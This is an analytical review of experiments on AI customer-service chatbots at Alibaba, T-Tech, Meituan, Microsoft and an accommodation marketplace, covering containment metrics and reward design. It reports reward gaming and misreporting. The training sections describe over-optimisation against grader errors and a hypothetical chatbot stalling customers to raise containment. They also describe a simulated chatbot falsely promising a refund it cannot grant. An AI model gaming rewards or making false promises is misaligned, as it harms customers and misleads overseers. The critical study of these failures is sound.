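Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 human agents at Alibaba with less than a year in the job. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agent could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Customers were still talking to a person, so this was not a test of a chatbot. But the paper reports both the before-and-after averages for the agents who got the assistant and the estimates from the randomised comparison. Comparing the two shows how far a dashboard based on the averages alone would have misstated the assistant's effect.

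| Measure | Before | During | Change on a dashboard | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | 534.2 s | 507.6 s | −26.6 s | −5.7 s |
| Time to identify the problem | 41.2 s | 38.6 s | −2.6 s | −3.2 s |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.27 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 43% | 40% | −3 points | −1.2 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 39% | 39% | None | None detectable |

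A manager who saw only the dashboard would credit the assistant with shortening chats by 27 seconds, or 5%. The randomised estimate is about 6 seconds, or 1.1%, so most of the drop would probably have happened without the assistant. The four weeks included the Lunar New Year, which may have changed what customers wrote in about. The two columns are not fully comparable because the randomised estimates also adjust for workload, but that adjustment is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The dashboard would also have understated the time saved in identifying the problem.

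Comparing the human agents who used the assistant with those who ignored it would also be misleading. Agents with lower past ratings and longer chats used it more, so they could have looked worse than the others even if the assistant helped them. Ni and colleagues avoid this by comparing all agents who had access to it with all agents who did not.

Even with random assignment, a company must still decide which outcome it should care about. The assistant improved speed and ratings but made no detectable difference to repeat contact. Ni and colleagues fairly argue that it created value through a better service experience, since a customer who gets the same solution sooner and more pleasantly is better off. However, a company that recorded only ratings could easily have announced that it was solving more problems.

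Although the averages don't show it, the assistant led to lower ratings and more repeat contacts for the fifth of human agents with the highest past ratings. The researchers suspect that it disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

### Alibaba's supervised chatbot

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a later experiment that is more relevant to containment because the chatbot dealt with customers itself. It took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 human agents to work with a new chatbot built on a large language model and 345 to work without it. The customers had problems that an older, rule-based chatbot had already failed to solve. Alibaba then classed each chat by whether it was standard enough for the new chatbot to attempt.

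In the treated group, the new chatbot handled the eligible chats while a human agent watched and could take over. The same agents handled the ineligible chats themselves. In the control group, human agents handled all chats. Eligible chats made up only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study.

| Outcome | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
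| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which gives 16.8% for eligible chats. The table converts them exactly.)

Eligible chats became shorter, but customers liked them less. Repeat contact, which Alibaba used as a proxy for resolution, did not clearly change.

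The main analysis found no clear change in repeat contact, but it could have missed a small one. For eligible chats, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. The data were so noisy that the analysis would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 4 points or more. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The paper concludes that the chatbot "does not materially affect the likelihood of ultimate issue resolution", but the data are also compatible with modest harm.

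Modest harm to customers would offset only part of the company's time savings. The average chat lasted 462 seconds. If eligible chats were about that long, the chatbot saved roughly 72 seconds on each. Assuming that a second chat takes as long as a first, a rise of 2.3 points in repeat contact would use up about 11 of those seconds, and a rise of 5.2 points would use up about 24. A company that counted only time would keep the chatbot in either case. Its decision could change if it also counted *L*, the future profit it loses when customers leave, but the experiment did not record that.

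The best evidence in the chatbot's favour comes from the ineligible chats, which outnumbered the eligible ones 16 to 1. They got slightly faster and earned higher ratings. Human agents who had the chatbot switched away from these chats less often, apparently because they had less other work competing for their attention. The average rating across all chats, if anything, went up. Taking easy work off human agents therefore seems to produce the benefit that the theory predicts, but the customers who benefited were not the ones who had to deal with the chatbot.

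### What happened after each type of transfer

Some customers stayed with the chatbot to the end, and others reached a human agent in one of three ways. Monitoring software started a "technical" transfer when a request went beyond what the chatbot could do, and an "emotional" transfer when the customer showed frustration or doubt. Human agents could also take over on their own initiative. The researchers paired 11,069 of the chatbot's chats with similar chats from the control group, based on factors including the type of problem, the customer's history, and the mood and urgency of the first message.

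| Type of chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical transfer | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional transfer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Transfer started by the human agent | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No transfer | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |

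The containment rate was therefore about 35%. A containment report would count the contained chats as successes. They took about half as long as their matches (the paper reports a 64.6% reduction, again unconverted), but customers rated them almost as badly as the chats that ended in an emotional transfer. The report would count technical transfers as failures. Those chats took some extra time because of the transfer, but the customers were about as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start, and they were no more likely to come back.

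The researchers attribute the low ratings of contained chats to the chatbot's communication style, and they may well be right. But their explanation relies on repeat contact not having risen, and a customer who gives up for good may leave a low rating without contacting the company again. If many more customers had given up, some would probably have tried again within seven days, which limits how much of the drop customers giving up could explain.

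The comparisons in this table are not randomised, and the way chats are sorted into groups biases them. A chat counts as an emotional transfer because the customer became frustrated partway through. Its match in the control group only began in a similar way, and most chats that begin that way go fine. The emotional group would therefore look bad even if human agents handled its chats as well as possible. The bias favours the contained group, which excludes every chat that visibly went wrong.

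A rough check is to average the matched effects across the four groups, weighted by group size. The average effect on ratings is −0.45, close to the randomised result of −0.41. The two methods agree less on duration, which was about 9% shorter in the matched average and 15.5% shorter in the randomised test.

The paper also claims that early intervention works better than waiting for the customer to get angry. Emotional transfers tended to come late in the chat. Human agents sent an average of 8.9 messages after these transfers, compared with 10.0 after technical ones, and the researchers rated them as showing less initiative. The researchers suggest that agents put in less effort when they think a chat is already lost. This is plausible, but agents also chose which chats to take over early and may have picked the ones they could save.

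Pay may have contributed. Human agents earned a sum per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for ineligible chats, but their pay for eligible chats depended only on the number of chats. Agents who took over angry customers from the chatbot therefore had little financial reason to serve them well, a problem described in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But pay cannot explain why technical transfers went so much better, because the same rule applied to them.

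### Fewer offers of a human agent at an accommodation marketplace

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, tested a redesigned chatbot at a "large accommodation marketplace", presumably Airbnb, where they all work. In the old version, one language model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new version, a large model chose what to do from fixed options, such as looking up a booking or transferring the user. A smaller model, which could not start a transfer, then wrote the reply.

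The company randomly assigned each user to the old or the new version. By 5 March 2026, 1,328 users had been assigned to the old version and 1,346 to the new one.

| Measure | Old version | New version | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that route the user to a human agent after a request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −4.1 to −0.9 points |
| Replies that offer a human agent | 9.56% | 2.49% | −8.1 to −5.8 points |
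| Actual handoffs to human agents | 8.56% | 8.20% | Not given |
| Users solving the problem themselves | Not given | 5.1 points higher | −2 to +12 points |

Offers of a human agent fell by about three-quarters, but handoffs hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the new chatbot simply mentions human agents less often, and that the steady handoff rate is evidence that it transfers enough people.

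The figures have a plausible innocent explanation. The old version could offer an agent's help without selecting a transfer, and a user might see that offer three times before accepting it once. Removing the redundant offers would lower the percentage of replies that offer an agent without blocking anyone from reaching one.

But the steady total is weaker evidence than the paper makes it out to be. With groups this small, the uncertainty in the handoff rate is about two points either way if the percentages refer to users. The results are then compatible with handoffs falling by nearly 30% or rising by about 20%. (The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of users, so they probably refer to sessions, and the true range may be somewhat narrower.)

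A steady total can also hide a change in who gets transferred. Some users might accept an offer of a human agent but never think to ask for one. If the new chatbot stopped making that offer, those users would drop out of the total. Users who got nowhere with the new chatbot and insisted on a person could take their place. Service would then be worse for people who don't ask for an agent, even though the total stayed the same.

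The test also compares the new version's handoff rate only with the old version's. If the old version transferred too few people, a new version with the same rate does too. The figures make a very large drop in transfers unlikely, but they do not show that the right number of people are transferred.

Other evidence in the paper is mixed. The company replayed logged conversations through both versions, and nearly all the requests that the old version had routed to a human agent still went to one. This is reassuring, but it makes the 45% fall in replies offering a human agent during the live test harder to explain. In automated grading, the new version solved the problem about as often as the old one (84.4% of replies against 83.9%) and was correct slightly less often (91.7% against 92.6%). So the chatbot was much less likely to offer a person but not noticeably better at answering. Human reviewers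 also listed missed transfers among its most common errors.

Of the cases where the old version offered a person and the new one handled the matter itself, 12.9% were about check-in or access and 8.8% were about a host who did not respond. This gives some reason for concern, because a guest locked out of a flat at night probably needs a person. The company has some protection because separate software sends safety-sensitive messages straight to human agents, users can ask for a person at any point, and staff review flagged conversations afterwards.

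A longer run of the experiment, from 24 February to 14 April, covered about 139,000 sessions in each group. It found a clear gain in self-solving of about 1.8 points, down from 5.1 points in the early results, and a fall in escalations of about 1.7 points. If self-solving means that the user did not go on to a human agent, these two results may largely measure the same change, and neither shows that the user's problem was solved. The paper reports no satisfaction scores or repeat contacts for either period.

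### Three tests of selective automation

Most chatbots keep answering until the customer asks for a person. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech that stops when its confidence is low.

The system learns from records of what human agents click and type. At first it only suggests actions, and human agents accept or correct them. T-Tech uses those decisions to train a second model, which estimates how likely a proposed action is to be right. In the final stage, the system sends a message or closes a chat only if this estimate is high enough. Otherwise, a human agent takes over until the system can continue.

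T-Tech sets the threshold so that human agents would have accepted a chosen share of the important actions, for example 90%. The containment rate then depends on that threshold, whereas a containment target fixes the rate first.

T-Tech randomly assigned customers in three tests. The tests measured the average time human agents actively spent on each customer, counting fully automated sessions as zero.

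| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Control | Selective automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents only | 15,500 | 7 | 227 s | 139 s | −39% |
| Rule-based chatbot, with human agents as backup | 77,000 | 32 | 125 s | 105 s | −16% |
| Same system, but a human agent confirms the final step | 17,000 | 7 | 188 s | 150 s | −20% |

In the first test, the system completed 45% of sessions without a human agent. For the third test, the paper reports a 25% reduction in time, but its averages give 20%. Dividing the time saved by the new time instead of the old one gives 25%.

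These results also show why a control group is necessary. The second test compared the two systems directly and found that the language model saved more labour than the rule-based chatbot. Comparing the 139 seconds from the first test with the 125 seconds from the second would lead to the opposite conclusion. The same automated system took 105 seconds per customer in one test and 150 in another, probably because the tests covered different kinds of requests.

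The quality checks were more thorough than in most of this literature. Each day, trained evaluators scored random samples of 400 chats from 0 to 100 without knowing how T-Tech had handled them. They used the company's standard form for assessing employees, which asks first whether the customer's issue was resolved but also deducts points for faults such as filler words and dry phrases, so the score partly measures manners. Three people independently scored each chat in a subset and largely agreed. Borovkov and colleagues found no significant difference in quality in any of the three tests, but they do not report the scores, so a reader cannot tell how large a decline the tests could have missed.

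These reviews also cover customers who stop replying, whom the automation rate can count as successes. If the system is waiting for a reply and the customer doesn't write back in time, the session counts as automated, and any later message counts as a new session.

Time per customer is a better measure than time per conversation because it includes the time human agents spend on customers who give up on the system and return during the test. The saving of 39% should therefore account for most quick returns, *rc* in the earlier formula. It does not account for *L* or for customers who return after the test week. T-Tech says it monitors returns and satisfaction scores in daily operation, but the paper gives no results for either.

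### Tests that recorded later outcomes

Containment and repeat contact can improve together. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports another test at T-Tech, lasting eight days, in which a chatbot trained on verified claims raised the automation rate from 63.3% to 80.8% while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This suggests that higher containment need not leave customers worse served, although 48 hours is a short window for measuring repeat contact.

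A test in online sales recorded a wider range of outcomes. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports that a sales chatbot raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% across 85 shopping sites, compared with having no chatbot. The researchers also tracked returns, cancellations, claims and complaints, which all stayed within safety margins set in advance. A chatbot that talks people into buying things they don't want could raise revenue for a week and lower it later, and at least some of that damage would appear in returns and cancellations.

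Setting a margin in advance is also better than checking whether the harm is statistically significant, because a small or noisy test will often miss real harm. Suppose Alibaba had decided beforehand to accept at most a 2-point rise in repeat contact for eligible chats. The confidence interval reached 5.2 points, so the chatbot would not have passed. The test would not have proved it harmful either, and Alibaba would have needed a larger one.

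Such a test would be feasible for a big company. If 43% of customers contact the company again, as in the Alibaba experiment, detecting a 1-percentage-point change with 80% probability takes about 38,000 customers in each group. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,500. The early results from the accommodation marketplace come from even fewer users, so they could have missed a substantial change in repeat contact, had it been measured. These sample sizes assume the company randomises individual customers. Randomising human agents usually requires more chats, because each agent's chats tend to resemble one another.

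None of the customer-service tests reports whether customers were still buying months later, so *L* remains unknown.

### Limits of these experiments

The tests compare whole systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of making it harder to reach a human agent. The accommodation marketplace changed its chatbot's models, instructions and speed at the same time as its approach to human agents.

The choice of whom to randomise also matters. At Alibaba, a customer might reach a human agent with the chatbot on Monday and one without it on Thursday, so it would be hard to link that customer's later spending to either. Randomising customers, as T-Tech did, keeps each person in one group, but both of T-Tech's groups shared the same pool of human agents. If automation shortened the queue, customers in the control group benefited too, and the test would understate the benefit of shorter waits.

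The two Alibaba experiments lasted 17 days and four weeks, and two of T-Tech's three tests lasted a week. People may not have adjusted to a new system in that time. Customers can learn to demand a person immediately, or learn that the chatbot is good and stop demanding one. Alibaba also gave each system to all of its human agents the day after the experiment ended, which left no control group for measuring later effects. A company could avoid this by keeping a few percent of its customers on the old system for a year, although it would lose some savings and those customers might get worse service.

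Each experiment also took place within a single company, with its own mix of requests. The chatbot in the Taobao experiment attempted only standardised problems, and T-Tech's system depended on well-structured procedures. None of the experiments focuses on cases where the company profits if the customer gives up, such as cancelling a subscription or claiming a large refund. Companies are most tempted to block transfers in these cases, so good results elsewhere may not carry over to them.

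The researchers who ran these tests often work for the company whose system they tested. The T-Tech and accommodation-marketplace papers were written entirely by employees, and the Alibaba papers, though mostly by university researchers, each have at least one company author. The figures may still be right, and the Alibaba researchers did publish an unflattering fall in ratings. Selective publication is probably a bigger problem, because a company that finds its chatbot is driving customers away has good reason to fix it quietly. Outsiders also cannot check the published results, because the customer records are private.

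## Training chatbots on satisfaction, resolution and cost

The live tests compared finished chatbots. Developers can also use a service measure earlier, as the score a chatbot learns from. The training process then searches for ways to improve that score, so the company no longer depends on a manager to find them.

### How a measure becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes how this works for chatbots that do tasks such as finding a restaurant. The chatbot records what the customer has asked for, chooses an action, such as a question or an answer, and receives a reward. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, to maximize the total reward over the conversation.

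The company decides what earns the chatbot a reward during training. It might give a point when the customer says the problem is solved, or for every conversation that ends without a transfer. These rewards are the only information the training process has about what the company wants.

Suppose a company chooses the second option, and a customer has a problem that only a human agent can solve. If the chatbot transfers the customer, it scores 0. If it asks another question, the customer may give up, which scores 1, or insist on a person, which scores 0. If 40% give up, asking another question scores 0.4 on average, so training makes the chatbot do this more often, even if nobody planned it.

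A manager with a containment target would have to think of a trick such as hiding the transfer button, and might reject it as unfair to customers. Training has no such check unless developers build one in. But a chatbot can learn only tricks that use the actions available to it, so one that does not control the transfer button cannot learn to hide it.

### Survey answers as a reward at Microsoft

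Microsoft trained parts of its support chatbot on customers' answers. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version, and *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later one. Both versions used contextual bandits, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that rewards one choice at a time instead of planning a whole conversation. The software chose which help topics to show and when to ask the customer to clarify.

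The main reward was the customer's answer when the chatbot asked whether it had solved the problem. Microsoft also monitored requests for human agents but did not train the chatbot on them.

In one part of the system, the software counted the "yes" and "no" answers for each topic. Eight "yes" and two "no" answers gave an estimated success rate of (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 75%. The software then drew a random value from the plausible range around each estimate and ranked the topics by it, so topics with little data could still rank high. It ignored customers who skipped the question, so the estimate would still have been 75% if 90 more people had chosen the topic and left without answering.

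Sajeev and colleagues report that in A/B tests the resolution rate rose by over 12% and transfers fell by over 4%, both in relative terms. The fall in transfers is the more convincing evidence, because nothing in the reward favoured fewer transfers, whereas Microsoft measured resolution with the same survey question it had used to train the chatbot.

Karampatziakis and colleagues explain that Microsoft's system also had to respect a customer's request for a human agent, and the learning software could not try anything else. This rule would have blocked the trick of asking another question, at least for customers who asked for a person outright.

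### Over-optimisation

Customers answer too few surveys to score every trial reply, so developers often have a second language model score the replies in the role of customer or reviewer. These scores contain errors that training can exploit. If the scoring model slightly overrates apologies, for example, a chatbot that apologises more will keep gaining points after customers have stopped benefiting. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. It is chiefly a regressional or extremal Goodhart failure, produced by the training process itself.

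One defence is to penalise a new chatbot for behaving too differently from the old one. Karampatziakis and colleagues did this in 2019, though mainly because logs of the old chatbot's behaviour are of little use for evaluating a very different one.

### Satisfaction with a limit on vouchers

In February 2026, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan published *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, which describes a method of training chatbots that rewards satisfaction and penalises cost. They trained chatbots to handle complaints about food deliveries, such as cold meals and missing items. The chatbots could not issue refunds but could offer vouchers, which the researchers wanted in fewer than 30% of conversations. The method counts the cost of vouchers, not of human agents' time, although a company could penalise transfers to human agents in the same way.

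Language models played the customers. The researchers used real chat logs to build 43 personality profiles and combined them with four kinds of demand, from insisting on a full refund to just wanting someone to note the complaint. Each of the chatbot's turns then earned

reward = final satisfaction + turn score − *λ* × voucher

Final satisfaction is the simulated customer's rating at the end of the conversation. For the turn score, another language model graded each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles, such as establishing the facts before proposing a solution. The last term applies only when the chatbot issues a voucher. The penalty *λ* rises when the voucher rate has been over the limit and falls when the rate drops below it.

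These are the results for the harder of two sets of simulated customers:

| Chatbot | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with instructions only | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash, with instructions only | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to imitate good past chats | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the new reward | 3.05 | 27.5% |

The new method had the highest satisfaction and the fewest vouchers. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because none of the other chatbots had been trained to stay within the voucher limit. A smaller model trained with the same reward scored 2.74 and slightly exceeded the limit, at 30.8%.

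Vouchers seem to have added little to satisfaction in this simulation. Without the cost penalty, the smaller model's voucher rate rose to 38.8%, but satisfaction was 2.60, no better than with the penalty. A fixed penalty cut the voucher rate to 24.6% and satisfaction to 2.52. The differences in satisfaction are small enough that some may be noise.

Training on the turn score alone, which rewarded only following procedure, had a clearer effect. The smaller model scored slightly higher for logic than under the full reward (10.21 against 10.07 out of 12), but satisfaction was only 2.42 and vouchers rose to 41.2%.

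The 30% limit is a budget and does not depend on how many customers deserve a voucher. If half of them do, a chatbot that stays within the limit must deny a deserved voucher to at least 20% of all customers. Gao and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their grading guide also rewards treating customers differently by temperament, so two people with the same cold meal could get different results. The best reply to a hostile customer firmly refuses unreasonable demands and ends the conflict quickly, while the best reply to a friendly one proactively offers compensation once the customer is clearly not at fault.

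### What a simulated customer can stand for

A simulated customer can stand in for a real one during a conversation. It can simulate refusing to send a photograph, reacting to a cold reply or running out of patience. The chatbot can try thousands of bad approaches on it without hurting anyone, whereas no company could responsibly test them on real customers.

But the simulated customer has no real meal or money at stake, and it doesn't exist after the chat ends. In one of the paper's examples, a customer demands a refund and refuses to send a photograph. The chatbot, which has no power to issue refunds, replies that it will "initiate the refund process immediately". The conversation then ends with a satisfaction rating of 2 out of 5. The grading model gave the chatbot 12 out of 12 for logic, even though promising a refund loses a point under the grading guide.

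A real customer would later contact the company again or stop ordering (*r* and *L* in the earlier formula), but the simulation ends before then, so this reward cannot penalise either outcome. It can penalise a false promise only if the grading model detects it.

Gao and colleagues do not compare the simulated ratings with ratings from real customers, so it is also unclear how closely the two correspond. They used a different language model to play the customers in the final test, which makes it less likely that the chatbot had merely learned one model's quirks, but both models worked from the same kind of profile. They acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways the simulation misses and that the grading model may be biased.

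Their results on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated service tasks, come closer to measuring resolution. In its retail and airline tasks, a chatbot succeeds only if it gives the customer the necessary information and leaves the company's database in the correct state, for example, with the right order marked as refunded. The larger model completed 47.4% of retail tasks and 28.0% of airline tasks, compared with 43.9% and 20.0% for the version that imitated past chats.

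### Why past human replies were unreliable targets

A company can train a chatbot on its records of real customers instead of inventing customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the T-Tech study, started with human agents' past replies to questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. In the study's live test, automation rose and repeat contact fell.

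Copying even good human agents is risky because they often knew things that the chatbot could not. The researchers split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and had a language model check each one against the documents and customer records available to the chatbot. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support. Roughly half of those depended on missing or incomplete customer data, and the rest on undocumented rules and procedures. For example, a human agent who had looked at an internal screen might correctly write that a bonus would arrive on Friday, but a chatbot that learned to copy the sentence would be making up the date.

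A manual review found that human agents' mistakes affected at most about 5% of the examples. The one-quarter figure may be an overestimate. In a sample of 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the checking model flagged were false alarms, but it also missed a tenth of the real ones. If those rates held throughout, the true share would be about 18%.

The researchers removed the unsupported claims and trained on the rest. The resulting chatbot addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases, probably because the deleted claims had often been the useful part. They then trained another version to imitate GPT-5.5, a stronger language model that had used the chatbot's tools, and this version addressed the need in 80.4% of cases.

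### How the reward changed as faults appeared

The final chatbot learned from rewards instead. For each past conversation, it produced eight trial replies, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. It produced about 82,000 replies over the whole run.

The reward began with two quantities. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the evidence retrieved by the chatbot supports. Coverage is the share of the human agent's verified claims that the reply includes. The researchers tested different rewards on 500 past conversations that the old chatbot had failed to finish:

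| Reward | Answers with errors | Replies that address the customer's need | Replies that give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Both, equally weighted | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Bonus for looking up documents | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Penalty for breaking service rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| More weight on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
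| Penalties for recurring faults | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Penalties for length and format (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

From the fourth row on, each reward adds to or revises the previous one. A language model judged the first two measures, and the "errors" it counted include breaches of service rules as well as unsupported claims.

When the chatbot was scored on coverage alone, it could add unsupported claims without losing points, and about three-quarters of its answers contained errors. It could score well on precision alone by answering briefly or leaving parts of the question unanswered. Combining the two measures led the chatbot to almost stop consulting the company's documents and answer from memorised patterns instead.

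A bonus for looking up the right sections reduced errors, but when the researchers doubled it, errors rose again, to 30.7%. They suspect that the larger bonus let the chatbot reach the maximum reward with a less accurate answer, so it had less to gain from improving. This is a small example of a useful proxy becoming harmful when the reward gives it too much weight.

The chatbot could also break company rules by saying something true, such as telling an invited friend how much the inviter would earn, so the researchers added a penalty for such violations.

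They then changed how the reward combines precision (*p*) and coverage (*c*). The old reward was their harmonic mean, 2*pc* ÷ (*p* + *c*), and the core of the new one was *p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*). Under the old formula, a full reply with support for 60% of its claims (*p* = 0.6, *c* = 1) scores 0.75, while a cautious reply with support for every claim but half the coverage it should have (*p* = 1, *c* = 0.5) scores 0.67. Under the new formula, the cautious reply scores higher, at 0.65 to the full reply's 0.60.

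The largest late improvement came from human feedback. Support-quality assessors reviewed 674 of the chatbot's answers, and the researchers turned the assessors' complaints into ten checks for recurring faults, such as misleading explanations of delayed bonuses. With these checks, more replies addressed the customer's need and fewer contained errors.

The final chatbot gave an answer far more often than the version that imitated GPT-5.5 (88.9% of replies against 60.2%) and made fewer errors (8.6% of answers against 13.6%). However, it addressed the customer's need less often (71.5% of cases against 80.4%). GPT-5.5 judged replies both in training and in this comparison, so the final chatbot may be over-optimised for GPT-5.5's judgements. But three other language models and, later, human assessors also found fewer errors in the final version, so the improvement in accuracy is probably real.

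### The live tests

T-Tech first compared several versions on 19,118 customers over nine days:

| Version | Automation | Change in human agents' time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule-based chatbot | 63.3% | – | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not given |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Reward for human agents' style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
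| Final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The style version was trained to match reference answers written in human agents' style. In offline tests, a judging model rated it above the final version in 74.2% of comparisons that were not ties. With real customers, it automated less and saved much less time than the final version, so improving the researchers' proxy for helpfulness had not improved the service.

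The automation rate would also have been a poor measure of accuracy. The imitation version came within about two points of the final version on automation but made critical errors more than three times as often.

In the main test, automation rose to 80.8%. Assessors who did not know which chatbot they were reviewing found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new chatbot's interactions and 25.9% of the old one's. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Customers asked for a human agent about as often as before.

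Automation and measured quality therefore both rose in this test, but the old chatbot was a weak comparison. It followed a fixed tree of questions, and the new system also had better documents and tools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

The new chatbot's repeat contact rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than the old one's within 48 hours, but only 2.9 points lower within five days (39.8% against 42.7%). Between 48 hours and five days, another 10.9% of the new chatbot's customers came back, compared with 8.6% of the old one's. Some problems may have returned later instead of going away, although the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

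Agents' workload also fell by less than the share of conversations reaching them. That share dropped by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, while agents' time per conversation, averaged over all conversations, fell by 34%. If agents spent time only on the conversations that reached them, each one took about 26% longer than before, presumably because the chatbot now handled the easy ones.

Satisfaction did not improve. The new chatbot's average rating was 4.38, compared with 4.45 for the old one, but the difference was not significant. Only about one in eleven customers rated the new chatbot.

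After launch, automation rose further, to weekly averages of 84.4% to 87.8%, while satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, lower than in the test. Assessors found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, up from 9.3%. This is the pattern a critic of containment would expect, but the researchers warn that the mix of requests and the review samples may have changed. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the increase in automation caused the lower ratings and additional errors.

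The study did not measure whether customers received the bonuses they asked about or whether they stayed with the company. Assessors judged the advice, and their ratings are good evidence about the conversation but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. The chatbot could only look up information, so the results may not apply to one that cancels orders or moves money.

### Training directly on containment

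No public study since mid-2024 appears to have trained a chatbot directly on containment and reported the result, though older research or work that companies published elsewhere may include one. The chatbot that learns to ask one more question is therefore hypothetical, and its behavior is predicted from how training works rather than taken from a documented case.

The T-Tech reward did not include automation, although the researchers used automation to help choose which version to launch. But during training, transferring a customer to a human agent earned nothing unless the customer's last message contained words asking for a person, or the question seemed to need neither company documents nor customer records. The chatbot's instructions also told it to transfer customers when a dispute remained unresolved. If a customer kept rejecting its explanation without asking for a person, the instructions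 could therefore call for a transfer when another response would earn more. The paper does not report how often such customers reached a human agent.

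## What customers do and say: laboratory experiments and surveys

A chatbot that keeps asking questions raises containment only if some customers give up before they reach a person. The number who give up depends partly on how customers feel about a chatbot that may fail and transfer them to a person. Laboratory experiments can isolate this feeling because researchers set the chatbot's success rate and the length of every wait.

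### Choosing between a queue and a chatbot

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, paid people online to choose between two routes to a solution. On one route, they waited in a queue for a human agent, who always solved the problem. On the other, a chatbot answered immediately but succeeded only with a probability that participants knew in advance. If it failed, they joined the queue for a human agent.

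The problems were imaginary, but the waiting was real. Each participant made 33 choices, then sat through three of them, drawn at random, before collecting a fixed payment. In the version with short waits, each stage lasted 20 seconds on average. The human route then took 40 seconds, half in the queue and half with the agent. The chatbot route took 20 seconds, plus another 40 if the chatbot failed:

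average time = 20 + 40 × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chatbot's chance of success. Both routes take 40 seconds on average when *p* is 0.5, but the chatbot route takes 30 seconds when *p* is 0.75. The researchers varied this chance, the length of the chatbot conversation and the queue after a failure, so that someone who only wanted to save time would pick the chatbot in half of the choices.

Even when the chatbot was faster on average, only 30% to 90% of people chose it.

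To find out why, Kagan and colleagues recruited 771 people in the United States and analysed the 597 who passed their checks. They randomly assigned participants to three versions of the task. One labelled the routes "live agent" and "chatbot". Another removed the labels and made the routes look alike. The third also removed the uncertainty, so everyone on the second route went through both stages, with the times adjusted to keep the average the same.

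When the routes had no labels and no uncertainty, a person who cared only about time would have picked the two-stage route 5.5 times out of 11, counting a tie as half. Participants picked it 4.47 times on average with short waits and 4.32 times with long ones, so they were willing to lose time just to avoid being passed on. (In one sentence, the paper gives these averages for the other route, but that must be a mistake because it would reverse the conclusion.) Uncertainty put people off the two-stage route further. Kagan and colleagues call the combined effect "gatekeeper aversion".

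Calling the second route a chatbot had no detectable effect when waits were short, and the evidence for an effect is borderline when waits were long. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.046, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. In two preliminary tests, where both routes performed identically and differed only in labels and pictures, 56 of 113 people and 49 of 100 chose the "human". People seem to have disliked the process much more than they disliked dealing with a chatbot.

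A later experiment made the human route more realistic. Chatbot use fell by 7 percentage points when research assistants played the agents in a live chat, and by 10 points when participants had to hold down a button throughout their time with the "human". Kagan and colleagues recruited these participants separately and compared them with a group from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the different versions.

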